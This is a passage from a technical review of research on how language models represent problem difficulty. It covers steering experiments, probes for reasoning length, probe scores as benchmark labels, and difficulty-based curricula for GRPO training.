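Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, especially at α = −3. It also shortened the answers and made the model write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" lengthened the answers and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although accuracy on hard problems rose at α = 1.

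The gain in accuracy is odd if the model uses the signal to judge how much effort a problem needs, because treating a hard problem as easy should lead to more mistakes. The example that Lugoloobi and Russell print suggests another explanation. The task is to find how many positive numbers there are if their sum is 96, the sum of their squares is 144 and the sum of their cubes is 216. Without steering and at α = 3, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it ran out of space. At α = −3, it wrote some Python and gave the correct answer, 64.

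Stopping this kind of repetition could produce most of the reported effects. Suppose 20% of the unsteered answers get stuck repeating and run to a limit of 3,000 tokens, while the rest average 700. The overall average is 1,160. If steering stops half of the stuck answers from repeating, and those answers then also average 700 tokens, the overall average falls by 20% to 930, even though the other answers haven't changed. If 65% of the answers that no longer get stuck are correct, accuracy rises by 6.5 points.

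Lugoloobi and Russell partly agree, since they attribute the better accuracy to less "hallucination", by which they mean output like this. They also conclude that the difficulty representation may be functionally important for mathematical reasoning, but that conclusion needs stronger evidence. They tested one small model and report no comparison with random directions. Pushing a fragile model one way along a direction may well work better than pushing it the other way, whatever the direction represents. The extra code also complicates the result, because the direction may simply have pushed the model towards a style of answer that suits it.

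Two other studies show how to separate repetition from reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers models towards or away from the state in which they finish. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of answers fell into loops, so loops don't explain the changes in length. Above about 0.8, the models repeated steps without making progress. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures length only on answers that don't fail and reports the failure rate separately, because steering towards longer answers can cause more failures, which can be unusually long. Applying both checks to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would show whether steering changes anything besides how often the model loops.

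### Longer reasoning on problems that people find hard

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes longer outputs for AMC problems that students find harder. The link is stronger at higher reasoning effort. It also holds for problems the model can easily solve, so the model's own difficulty with a problem doesn't fully explain the extra length.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning amplifies a signal of human difficulty inside the model. Their data can't establish this, because they didn't intervene on the activations. Problems that are hard for students often need more steps, and therefore more tokens. Similarly, multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes more writing than multiplying two two-digit numbers, even if the person doesn't judge the difficulty first. A better test would compare problems whose shortest known solutions are equally long, and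 include only those that the model solves on every attempt.

### Do models plan how long to reason?

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* that models estimate the work ahead before they start reasoning. They studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, four of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They fitted linear probes to the activation at the marker that opens the model's reasoning, to predict how many tokens the reasoning would take. On held-out MATH problems, the correlations between predicted and actual lengths were above 0.8, and the highest was 0.84.

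Being able to predict an answer's length from a model's activations doesn't show that the model planned the length, because the length may be predictable from the text of the problem. Ishraq and colleagues could predict the length of Qwen3.5-4B's answers about equally well from the activations of four different models. At least three of those models didn't write the answers, so their activations can't have contained a plan for them.

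Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether activations from the start of the reasoning predict its length. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks. The predictions were poor on most tasks. Two exceptions were counting digits in a list and finding the largest sum of a subsequence, where the model works through the input item by item, so a longer input means longer reasoning. The predictions were unreliable when the model had to decide whether a path connects two points, a task where the length of the reasoning depends on the path instead of the input. Xu and colleagues used a small non-linear network to make the predictions, so the poor results aren't due to the limits of a linear probe.

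Sheng and colleagues have stronger evidence from steering. They subtracted the average activation at MATH level 1 from the average at each level from 2 to 5. The four resulting vectors point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and get longer as the level rises. Subtracting the same average from all four makes them somewhat similar, but if the five averages were unrelated, the similarity would be only about 0.5.

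They then added a multiple of the average vector, between −0.2 and 0.2, to the activations. Negative multiples shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, but did not change the length of the final answer. Positive multiples lengthened the reasoning. The vector works at least partly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. Subtracting the vector raises this probability, and adding it lowers it. The effect on this marker was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens.

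Positive steering also raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Most of the gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The largest improvement there, from 61.25% to 67.08%, corresponds to 14 more correct answers out of 240 if the model answered each problem eight times. On MATH500, no model gained more than 0.7 points.

These experiments are good evidence that a direction separating hard problems from easy ones can control when a model stops reasoning, but weaker evidence that the model normally sets its reasoning length this way. The vector contains everything that differs between easy and hard MATH problems, including topic and expected solution length. The main comparison is with unsteered runs, and nearly all the models build on Qwen.

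### Steering with control directions

Gjølbye and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the work on Qwen2.5-Math. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Sheng and colleagues used, while it reasoned about Codeforces problems. At each token they added

α · σ · d

where d is the difficulty direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. An α of 1 therefore shifts the activation by one standard deviation. They repeated the experiment with a random direction and with one at right angles to d.

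| α | Difficulty direction | Random direction | Right-angle direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 39,490 | 40,248 | 38,197 |
| 0 | 39,279 | 40,531 | 38,894 |
| 3 | 39,942 | 40,188 | 39,632 |

The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens. Raising α from −3 to 3 along the difficulty direction increased this average by about 1%. The three averages at α = 0 differ by 4% even without steering, so the experiment would have missed a small effect. It would have detected one as large as the 15% change that Lee and colleagues report for Qwen.

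The result is less decisive because Gjølbye and colleagues fitted this probe after removing the effect of reasoning length, which makes its direction less likely to control length. Ishraq and colleagues' steering experiment doesn't have this problem, because their probe predicted length directly, and they also found no measurable effect.

Gjølbye and colleagues also erased difficulty information from stored activations. They had found that harder problems produce straighter paths through activation space, after correcting for length, and they tested whether this pattern depends on the information that the probe finds. On Codeforces, removing three directions reduced the share of difficulty that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2%, but the correlation between difficulty and straightness only fell from 0.4829 to 0.4828. They conclude that the difficulty direction plays no causal role in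 the pattern. The erasure only weakly supports this, because removing three of 3,584 directions would barely change the shape of any path, and the model never ran with the altered activations.

Some directions control length and others don't, which may be because researchers choose them in different ways. Sheng and colleagues steered with the average difference between hard and easy problems, while Gjølbye and colleagues and Lugoloobi and Russell used probe weights. These methods can give different directions. Suppose difficulty adds d to the first of two numbers in an activation, and random variation n affects both equally, so that the activation is (d + n, n). The average difference between hard and easy problems points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the variation, so its weights are (1, −1). Steering along these weights would lower the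 second number, even though difficulty doesn't affect it.

Average differences don't always work either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares both methods in models that run the same layers repeatedly, using probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. The two directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. Steering along either changed the outputs but did not change success as intended, though each test used only six tasks.

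*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same result from a much larger experiment on a different property. Its probes predict how a model treats errors in its own reasoning, such as whether it carries them into the final answer. Across 11,556 generated answers, steering along a probe's direction did no better than steering along four random directions.

### Deciding when to stop

Models may not need an estimate of difficulty to reason longer on hard problems. They could check after each attempt whether the answer seems right, and try again if it doesn't. Suppose a model tries again after 50% of its attempts at an easy problem and 80% at a hard one. It will average two attempts at the easy problem and five at the hard one.

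*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a process like this in three 32-billion-parameter models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, although in about 87% of cases it was the same answer every time. After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then averaged the activations separately for high and low ratings and subtracted one average from the other.

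Steering towards high confidence from a proposal midway through the reasoning led the model to write about 1,300 fewer tokens and make four fewer further proposals, while steering towards low confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy hardly changed. A direction fitted to stopping changed the chance that the model would reconsider by about as much, but had much less effect on its stated confidence, so the confidence direction does more than stop the reasoning. Confidence is unlikely to fully explain when the models stop, though, because their ratings correlated only weakly with whether they stopped, at 0.15.

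An outside program can also use a difficulty estimate to shorten reasoning, even if the model itself doesn't. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to predict how much reasoning remains after each step. When the estimate is low, their program lowers the probability of words that start a new round of checking. On six benchmarks, this reduced the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 16 to 39% without lowering accuracy. An earlier method that suppresses such words regardless of difficulty used fewer tokens on MATH500 (2,702 versus 3,216) but was less accurate (89.6% versus 92.0%). In *DyCon*, the estimate affects the answers only through the program that acts on it.

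## Can probe scores replace human labels in a benchmark?

Probe scores can help in building a benchmark even if the model doesn't use the difficulty signal when it solves problems, because the scores only have to be accurate enough for their intended use.

### What a benchmark needs from difficulty labels

Benchmark builders use difficulty labels to choose problems and to report results separately for easy and hard ones. Suppose two models both solve 90% of easy problems, but one solves 60% of hard problems and the other 40%. Their scores would differ by 2 points on a benchmark where nine in ten problems are easy, and by 10 points on one where half are easy.

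Labels that rank problems in the wrong order distort this comparison. If 30% of the problems in each half of the balanced benchmark belong in the other half, the gap between the models on the "hard" half shrinks from 20 points to 14. The "easy" half shows a gap of 6 points, although the models are equally good at easy problems.

The spacing of the labels matters too. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a set of points on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They calculate how far the points would have to move, on average, to match a target such as an even spread. They also measure the largest gap between neighbouring points, counting the ends of the scale.

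Suppose a benchmark has five problems with difficulties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the target difficulties are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average distance from the target is 0.2, and the largest gap is 0.5, between the hardest problem and the top of the scale. If a probe gave the five problems exactly the target values, its scores would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the true difficulties but would not show that the benchmark has no hard problems. Sun and colleagues prove that when a model improves only within a range no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark can fail to detect the improvement, even with unlimited repeated runs.

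Labels should also work for new types of problem, because people often build a benchmark to cover something that older ones leave out. The labels should also be independent of the models under test. Suppose two models each solve 70% of a set of problems and their failures are unrelated. If the builder calls a problem hard when the first model fails it, the first model scores 0% on hard problems and the second scores 70%. A probe for human difficulty depends much less on the model it reads, but it could still underrate the difficulty of problems with a trap that this model tends to miss.

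### The annotator claim and the MATH500 test

Lee and colleagues write that their experiments "provide practical support for using LLMs as automatic difficulty annotators", and name benchmark construction as one use. But they don't build a benchmark, and most of their training labels came from GPT-4o. In their closest test, they apply the DeepMath probes without refitting to MATH500, where the difficulty levels come from people.

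| Model | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the right order | AUROC, levels 1–2 against 4–5 | Mean score, level 1 | Mean score, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.467 | 69.8% | 0.775 | 2.33 | 4.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.410 | 67.3% | 0.753 | 3.23 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.246 | 60.1% | 0.639 | 3.26 | 3.85 |

The probes put three to four pairs in ten in the wrong order, including many pairs that differ widely in difficulty. Even the Qwen probe rates a problem from the two easiest levels as harder than one from the two hardest about 22% of the time, and the DeepSeek probe does so 36% of the time. MATH's coarse levels don't explain these errors, because a perfect ranking would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the levels.

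Average scores rise with MATH level for all three models, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence of a consistent global ordering. For the DeepSeek model the rise is small, from 3.26 to 3.47 over the first four levels and then to 3.85 at level 5. MATH's levels don't correspond to DeepMath's, so it is hard to say how large the rise should be. The scatter is a bigger problem. If the scores are roughly normal, the AUROC implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points among problems of similar difficulty, which is more than the whole rise from level 1 to level 5. Stretching the scale wouldn't help, because it would increase the scatter by the same factor.

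The DeepSeek model has the best probe of the three on DeepMath, so its activations vary enough to predict those labels. Its probe's poor transfer is more likely due to reliance on cues that work within DeepMath and fail elsewhere than to the cause Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that training on another model's reasoning compressed the variation in difficulty in the model's activations. Under either explanation, a high correlation on the original dataset doesn't guarantee a high one on another.

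MATH500 may not be a very demanding test of transfer, because DeepMath's SimpleRL group probably comes from MATH too, so the probes may have trained on very similar problems.

### Asking a model how hard a problem is

The simplest alternative to a probe is to prompt a model for a difficulty rating. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* with over 20 models on four sets of exam questions with difficulty labels based on students' results. The average Spearman correlation between the ratings and the labels was 0.28. On maths questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, the average was 0.41 and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.56.

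Stronger models were not reliably better at rating difficulty. On SAT Math, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with the students' results, compared with 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ratings of advanced models bunched together at the easy end of the scale and agreed with each other more than with the students' results. Averaging the ratings of several models raised the correlation on SAT Math to at most 0.66. But Li and colleagues added the models in order of their accuracy on the same questions, so someone without human labels wouldn't know which models to include.

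Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, show that a model can rank questions by difficulty with some success and still assign badly wrong levels. They asked models to label questions from a reading and writing test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions correctly, calling 57% of them easy and 43% medium. Its Spearman correlation was still 0.457, not far below the 0.503 of GPT-4.1, which labelled some hard questions correctly. The newer GPT-5.4 correctly labelled fewer than 5% of the hard questions.

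ConvBERT, a much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 labeled questions, scored 0.625 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result from prompting was 0.578, for GPT-4.1. Both figures are the best of many settings on the same 217 test questions, so they are probably a little high.

Comparing two problems seems easier for models than rating one. A *Bradley–Terry model* turns such comparisons into a scale, using the IRT curve with one problem's difficulty in place of the solver's ability. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, found that comparisons beat direct ratings when open-weight models judged questions from two medical licensing exams. Combining the comparisons with the models' own answers and basic features of the questions gave correlations of 0.447 and 0.494.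 A single rating from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did about as well (0.443 and 0.488). Medical questions seem unusually hard to rate, since the best system in a 2024 competition on one of these exams reached only 0.25.

Comparisons also take more work. A set of 1,000 problems has 499,500 possible pairs, so researchers compare only a sample of them. *SynthRL* (2025), which generates training problems for models that read images, uses 128 comparisons per problem, which would be 128,000 for a set of this size.

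### Simulated students

A model can also simulate students. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a national assessment of American pupils, which publishes the share who answer each question correctly. When they asked models to estimate that share directly, the correlations with the real figures were between −0.14 and 0.15, even for GPT-4o.

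Acquaye and colleagues then prompted each model to answer as a pupil of a given grade and skill level, with 300 simulated pupils per class, and counted the correct answers. The correlations rose to between 0.40 and 0.78 for single models. Combining the best three models gave 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade, but they chose those three models for their results on these same questions. Averaging all ten models, which needs no human labels, gave 0.72 to 0.74.

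Li and colleagues had less success with simulated students. Telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The prompts may explain the difference, because Acquaye and colleagues described each skill level and Li and colleagues deliberately did not. The choice of model also matters, since Gemma models, which solved 56 to 83% of the pupils' questions, imitated the pupils better than Qwen and Llama models that solved over 90%. But being weaker at maths isn't enough to make a model a good imitator, as Llama-3.1-8B solved 81% and was among the worst.

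### Difficulty from models' solutions

Other methods have models solve the problems and measure features of their solutions. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared features of six models' solutions with ratings on the AoPS scale, using 1,000 problems from Omni-MATH and 1,000 from HARP, another set of competition problems. The most informative features, such as a solution's length and the probability of its least likely token, correlated with the ratings at roughly 0.35 to 0.40. A regression on all the features, together with the problem's length and whether the answer was right, explained 30% of the variation in ratings on HARP and 18% on Omni-MATH, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.55 and 0.43.

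On 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, the correlations of solution length and token probability with the difficulty ratings fell below 0.10. Some decline is normal because these problems cover only three levels, 7 to 9. But contestants' scores still correlated at 0.80 with the ratings across those levels, so the problems differed enough in human difficulty for the models' solutions to show a stronger correlation.

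Fitting IRT to the answers of many models doesn't fix this. Li and colleagues did so with 21 models, and the resulting difficulties correlated with human difficulty at only 0.39 on SAT Math and 0.13 on a medical exam. One reason is that most questions were too easy for the models. On SAT Math, 55% of the questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models, including a third of those that students found hardest. When nearly every model solves a problem, the models' answers contain almost no information about how hard it is for people.

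For a benchmark that compares models, however, pooled model difficulty may be the better label. Sun and colleagues use it to check 25 benchmarks. On most of these, they run 12 models of widely different ability up to 32 times per problem, which is up to 384,000 answers for 1,000 problems. The difficulty estimates stay stable when they refit them with each model left out in turn, which reduces the worry about independence.

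### Accuracy and cost

The table sets these methods beside the probes. The work for the probes doesn't include the labels needed to train them.

| Method | Tested on | Correlation with human difficulty | Work for 1,000 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same contests | AMC | 0.83 to 0.87 | 1,000 prompts to read |
| Probe trained on another dataset | MATH500 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 1,000 prompts to read |
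| Rating by one model | SAT Math | 0.03 to 0.56 | 1,000 ratings |
| Simulated class of 300 | School maths | 0.40 to 0.78 | 300,000 short answers |
| Length or token probability of a solution | HARP, Omni-MATH | About 0.35 to 0.40 | 1,000 solutions |
| IRT over 21 models | SAT Math | 0.39 | 21,000 answers |

The methods were tested on different problems, so the table can't be used to rank them. The wide range of contests in the AMC dataset raises the figures there, and word counts alone reach 0.72 or more. Running all six methods on the AMC problems would be useful. The table does show how much a probe depends on labels from the right kind of problem. Without them, it may do no better than a well-chosen model asked for a rating.

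Human results cost far more than probe scores and take longer to collect. Acquaye and colleagues estimate that a pilot study costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while their simulations take 4 to 48 hours on a graphics processor. According to Wang and colleagues, reviewing the results of new questions can take several months or even a year. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) notes that high-stakes tests often need hundreds of responses per question. A pilot also exposes the questions to outsiders, while a benchmark builder can run a probe on an open-weight model without sharing them.

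Many benchmarks don't have human labels this good. Ding and colleagues point out that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, uses the average of two experts' difficulty ratings on a four-point scale. A probe trained on a few hundred solve rates could well be more accurate than those averages, at least for problems similar to its training set.

### Labelling part of a benchmark by hand

A sensible compromise is to have people label some problems and use a probe to label the rest. If a team has 3,000 new contest problems, for example, it could draw 600 at random and give each to 300 people. This would take 180,000 attempts instead of the 900,000 needed for the full set.

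The team uses 400 of the 600 labelled problems to fit the probe and choose its layer, the same number that Lugoloobi and Russell used to fit each of their AMC probes. The probe then scores the 2,400 problems that nobody has attempted. The team uses the other 200 labelled problems only to check the probe's scores.

With 200 problems and a correlation of 0.85, the audit's margin of error is about ±0.04. That is precise enough to approve or reject the probe as a whole, but the overall correlation can hide a failure on one kind of problem. If the 200 problems are split equally among five contests, each contest has only 40, and a correlation of 0.70 within one contest has a margin of about ±0.16. A team that wants reliable scores within every contest needs a larger audit or fewer contests.

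The audit should also compare average scores with average labels at each level to check the spacing. To check independence, the team can compare each tested model's results on easy and hard problems under probe scores and under human labels. Using a probe on a model that isn't being tested helps only partly, since models tend to make similar mistakes about difficulty.

If the probe fails for some topic or contest, people can label more of those problems, along with problems whose scores fall close to a boundary between levels. These extra problems shouldn't count towards the audit. The team picked them because the probe was likely to get them wrong, so including them would make the probe look worse than it is on the rest.

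Probe scores and human attempts can also be combined for the same problem. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even imperfect predictions make IRT estimates more precise when there are few responses. A rough calculation shows how much a probe contributes. Suppose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on the IRT scale, and each person has about a 50% chance of solving the problem. Then n attempts give an estimate with a variance of 4/n, while a probe with correlation r leaves a variance of 1 − r². The two are equal when

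n = 4 / (1 − r²)

A probe with a correlation of 0.85 is therefore about as informative as 14 people's attempts, and one with 0.47 is about as informative as 5. Even a useless probe is equivalent to 4 attempts in this formula, because knowing the overall spread of difficulties provides some information. A good probe can thus replace a very small pilot, but it provides far less information than the 300 attempts behind each human label in this example.

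*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) builds this kind of prediction into IRT. It uses records of who solved which questions to train a function that predicts difficulty from a question's content, instead of estimating each question's difficulty separately. The function can then estimate the difficulty of a question nobody has attempted. Because it is trained on past responses, it needs new ones when the type of question changes.

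### Problems harder than any in the training set

Builders often want new problems precisely because they are harder than the old ones, and this is where automatic labels are least trustworthy. Predictions fitted by least squares tend to be pulled towards the average. If scores and labels are roughly normal with mean μ, problems of true difficulty y get an average score of

μ + r²(y − μ)

With a mean difficulty of 5 and a correlation of 0.85 between probe scores and human labels, level 9 problems get an average score of 7.9. Level 11 problems, which are harder than any in the training set, would average 9.3 even if the same pattern continued, so they would look like ordinary hard problems. Lee and colleagues' Qwen probe doesn't underrate level 9 problems on average, but its training doesn't test whether its scores keep rising for harder problems.

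Helzerman and colleagues show that a difficulty predictor can do badly outside the range of its training labels. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to sort problems into levels from the problem's text and a human solution. A version trained on HARP, which has six levels, was wrong by 1.61 levels on average when tested on all nine levels of Omni-MATH, compared with 0.68 for a version trained on Omni-MATH. When both versions used only levels 1 to 6, their errors on Omni-MATH were 0.86 and 0.60, so much of the original difference came from levels that the HARP version could not predict. A linear probe can at least produce a score above its highest training label.

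Training on problems at the right difficulty levels may not be enough, either. A probe trained on other Omni-MATH problems at levels 7 to 9 predicted the correct level for 11 of 36 Putnam problems, about what random guessing would get. One trained on Putnam problems got 18 right. With so few test problems, the difference could be due to chance, but neither probe is accurate enough to label a benchmark.

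Human results are also less precise for very hard problems, because so few people solve them. With 300 attempts, the standard error on the IRT scale is about 0.12 for a problem that half of people solve, but 0.58 if only 1% solve it. Recruiting stronger contestants helps, as long as they also attempt some of the easier problems, which are needed to put both groups' results on the same scale. If that isn't possible, experts can compare the hardest problems in pairs, or the team can put them in an open-ended top level instead of giving each one a number.

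## Can probe scores order problems in a curriculum?

Curriculum learning means training a model on examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the order made no difference with very large or clean datasets, and others in which it helped, including some on reinforcement learning and mathematical reasoning. A curriculum needs difficulty scores for thousands of problems, and a probe could supply them with little compute. Whether those scores would suit a curriculum depends on how the model learns.

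### When GRPO learns nothing

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, has the model write a group of G answers to each problem. A program checks the answers and gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The training signal for answer i is its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one −0.54. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO sets every advantage to 0 and the model learns nothing from those answers.

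Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. All G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a useful group is

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For G = 8 and p = 0.5, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 1 − 2/256, or 0.99. For p = 0.05, the chance that all eight answers are wrong is 0.95^8 = 0.66, so the chance of a mix is 0.34. The formula is symmetric, so p = 0.95 also gives 0.34. Between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the chance of a mix is at least 0.83.

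In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) prove that the squared advantages in any useful group sum to G − 1, whether one answer is right or half of them are. By this measure, a problem's expected training signal depends only on U(p). When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly chosen MATH problems, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were useless.

The relevant quantity for a curriculum is the current model's success rate, not human difficulty. A contest problem that 5% of students solve is useless for training if the model always solves it. A perfect ranking by success rate isn't enough, because the trainer also needs to know which problems the model solves about 20% to 80% of the time.

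### The useful problems keep changing

A model's success rates rise as it trains, so problems move in and out of the useful range. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) measured this in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained with GRPO on GSM8K. They sampled 32 answers to each of 1,495 training problems at 14 points during training. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%.

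The ranking changed fairly little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements. But of the 270 problems that started with a success rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 (21%) were in that band at the end. Sampling error alone would probably have moved about a third of the 270 out of the band, so most of the turnover reflects real changes in success rate.

Li and colleagues also report that the success rate changed direction at least once on 53% of the problems, counting only changes of 0.125 or more. Much of this could be noise. For a problem with a constant 50% success rate, the difference between two measurements based on 32 answers each has a standard error of 0.125. When they counted only changes of at least 0.25, the share fell to 5%.

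Using old success rates to order problems does the most harm for easy problems. In a run with a fixed easy-to-hard order, the problems scheduled after step 2,500 had an average success rate of 85% before training and 94% by that step. If every problem had the average rate, the share of useful groups would have fallen from 72% to 38%. For the problems scheduled after step 5,500, the average rose from 40% to 56%, which hardly changes the share because both rates are near 50%.

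*Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out that on large datasets, stored success rates can become outdated before the model sees the same problem again. Training also makes some problems newly useful. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the number of problems out of the model's reach fell over three rounds of training.

### How probes changed during GRPO

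To study how difficulty probes change during training, Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a variant of GRPO on 8,890 MATH problems at levels 3 to 5. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. After every step, they saved the model and fitted new probes to its activations, one set for the human AMC labels and one for the GSM8K labels, which pool other models' results.

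Before training, the best AMC probe had a correlation of 0.82 and the best GSM8K probe 0.45. During training, the AMC probes held steady or improved, particularly in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes weakened by up to half in most early and middle layers.

Lugoloobi and Russell then tested whether the probes were stronger at the training steps where the model was more accurate. Because most things change during training, they first subtracted a straight-line trend over the steps from both quantities. The remainders were positively related for AMC (a slope of +6.66, p < 0.001) and negatively related for GSM8K (−0.63, p = 0.022). The difference in size between the slopes means little, since a slope depends on how much each probe's correlation varies. They conclude that human labels provide a stable signal that reinforcement learning amplifies, while difficulty estimates based on models' performance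 become misaligned as models improve.

The regression only weakly supports this. Accuracy usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. If the AMC correlation does the same, subtracting a straight line from each leaves two similar curves, which will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A GSM8K correlation that falls quickly and then levels off would produce a negative slope in the same way. The checkpoints also come from a single run of one model, and each is very similar to the one before, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

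The two sets of labels also cover different problems. The model trained on competition maths, which is much closer to AMC than to GSM8K's arithmetic word problems. Training could have preserved what the model encodes about competition problems and overwritten what it encodes about arithmetic word problems, regardless of who supplied the labels.

The GSM8K labels stayed the same as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved. The decline of the GSM8K probes is therefore weak evidence about probes fit to success rates measured from the model during training, which are the automated labels that GRPO needs. To compare these success rates with human labels, researchers could sample fresh answers to the AMC problems at each checkpoint, fit one probe to each kind of label, and then train models on the problems that each probe selects.

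A stable probe score also has a disadvantage in a curriculum, because it doesn't show when a problem has become too easy. But fixed labels from models can still give a useful order. Inamdar and colleagues sorted GSM8K problems using a series of increasingly strong models, keeping only problems that every model above some level solved and every model below it failed. Training small Qwen2.5 models on these problems from easy to hard worked better than training in random order or from hard to easy. These labels were fixed, like those Lugoloobi and Russell used for GSM8K.

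### Curricula based on measured success

Li and colleagues compared three curricula over three runs each. The first used a fixed order based on success rates measured once, before training. In the other two, the model answered each problem eight times during training and learned only from problems in a chosen difficulty band. One of these used only medium problems, those with three to five correct answers. The other, a staged curriculum, began with easier problems and moved to a harder band whenever progress stopped.

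| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Medium problems only | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to 2–4 right answers out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Staged, continued to 1–3 right answers out of 8 | 64.1% |

Staying with medium problems did no better than plain GRPO, although these problems are the most likely to give useful groups. The last stage lowered accuracy in all three runs, even though a problem with a 25% success rate still gives a useful group 90% of the time. The formula therefore predicts how often the model receives a signal, but not how much the model gains from that signal.

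The staged curriculum beat the fixed order by only 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points in the three runs, or about 3, 5 and 19 test problems. The comparison is slightly unfair to the staged curriculum, which had a smaller pool of training problems (6,833 instead of 7,473). Li and colleagues also chose the staged model's checkpoint without looking at the test set, while for the other methods they report the best test accuracy at any point in the run.

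The fixed order is the closest of these to what a probe could provide at the start of training. It achieved about half of the staged curriculum's gain over plain GRPO, so an order that becomes outdated can still help.

Sha and colleagues use measured success rates to reduce wasted answers. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, first answers each problem 16 times. Its success rates serve as starting estimates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the larger model's own results update them during training. In the first ten steps, 14% of answer groups were useless, compared with 20% without the starting estimates and 38% with random selection. Final accuracy hardly changed. Over 16 runs with and without the starting estimates, the difference on MATH500 was 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5.

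Their results also show why a difficulty score's overall correlation can be a poor measure of its value in training. Only 76 of their 250 problems had a success rate p with U(p) above 0.8.

| Source of difficulty estimates | Correlation with success rate, all 250 problems | Within the 76 useful problems |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's success rates | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| IRT over many models | 0.76 | 0.45 |
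| Length of a small model's reasoning | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Ranking very easy problems below very hard ones raises the first figure but doesn't help choose among the problems in between. IRT has a clear lead across all problems, but it shrinks to 0.07 within the useful group, and the two methods wasted about the same share of early groups.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' success probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a correlation of 0.64 on AMC problems, close to the smaller model's 0.62 here. A probe might therefore give starting estimates about as good as the smaller model's, although the problems differ and nobody has measured such a probe within the useful range.

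A good selection method may speed up training without raising final accuracy. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses problems that the model recently solved about half the time. Accuracy rose faster at first, but with heavy reuse it levelled off sooner and plain GRPO eventually caught up. *Prompt replay* also warns against testing GRPO methods only on Qwen2.5-Math, because these models can respond to spurious rewards in ways that invalidate comparisons. Many results in this area come from Qwen2.5-Math models.

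### Choosing problems from activations

No published experiment seems to have used a linear difficulty probe alone to choose or order problems for GRPO. The closest is *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses a probe to help decide how many answers the model generates for each problem.

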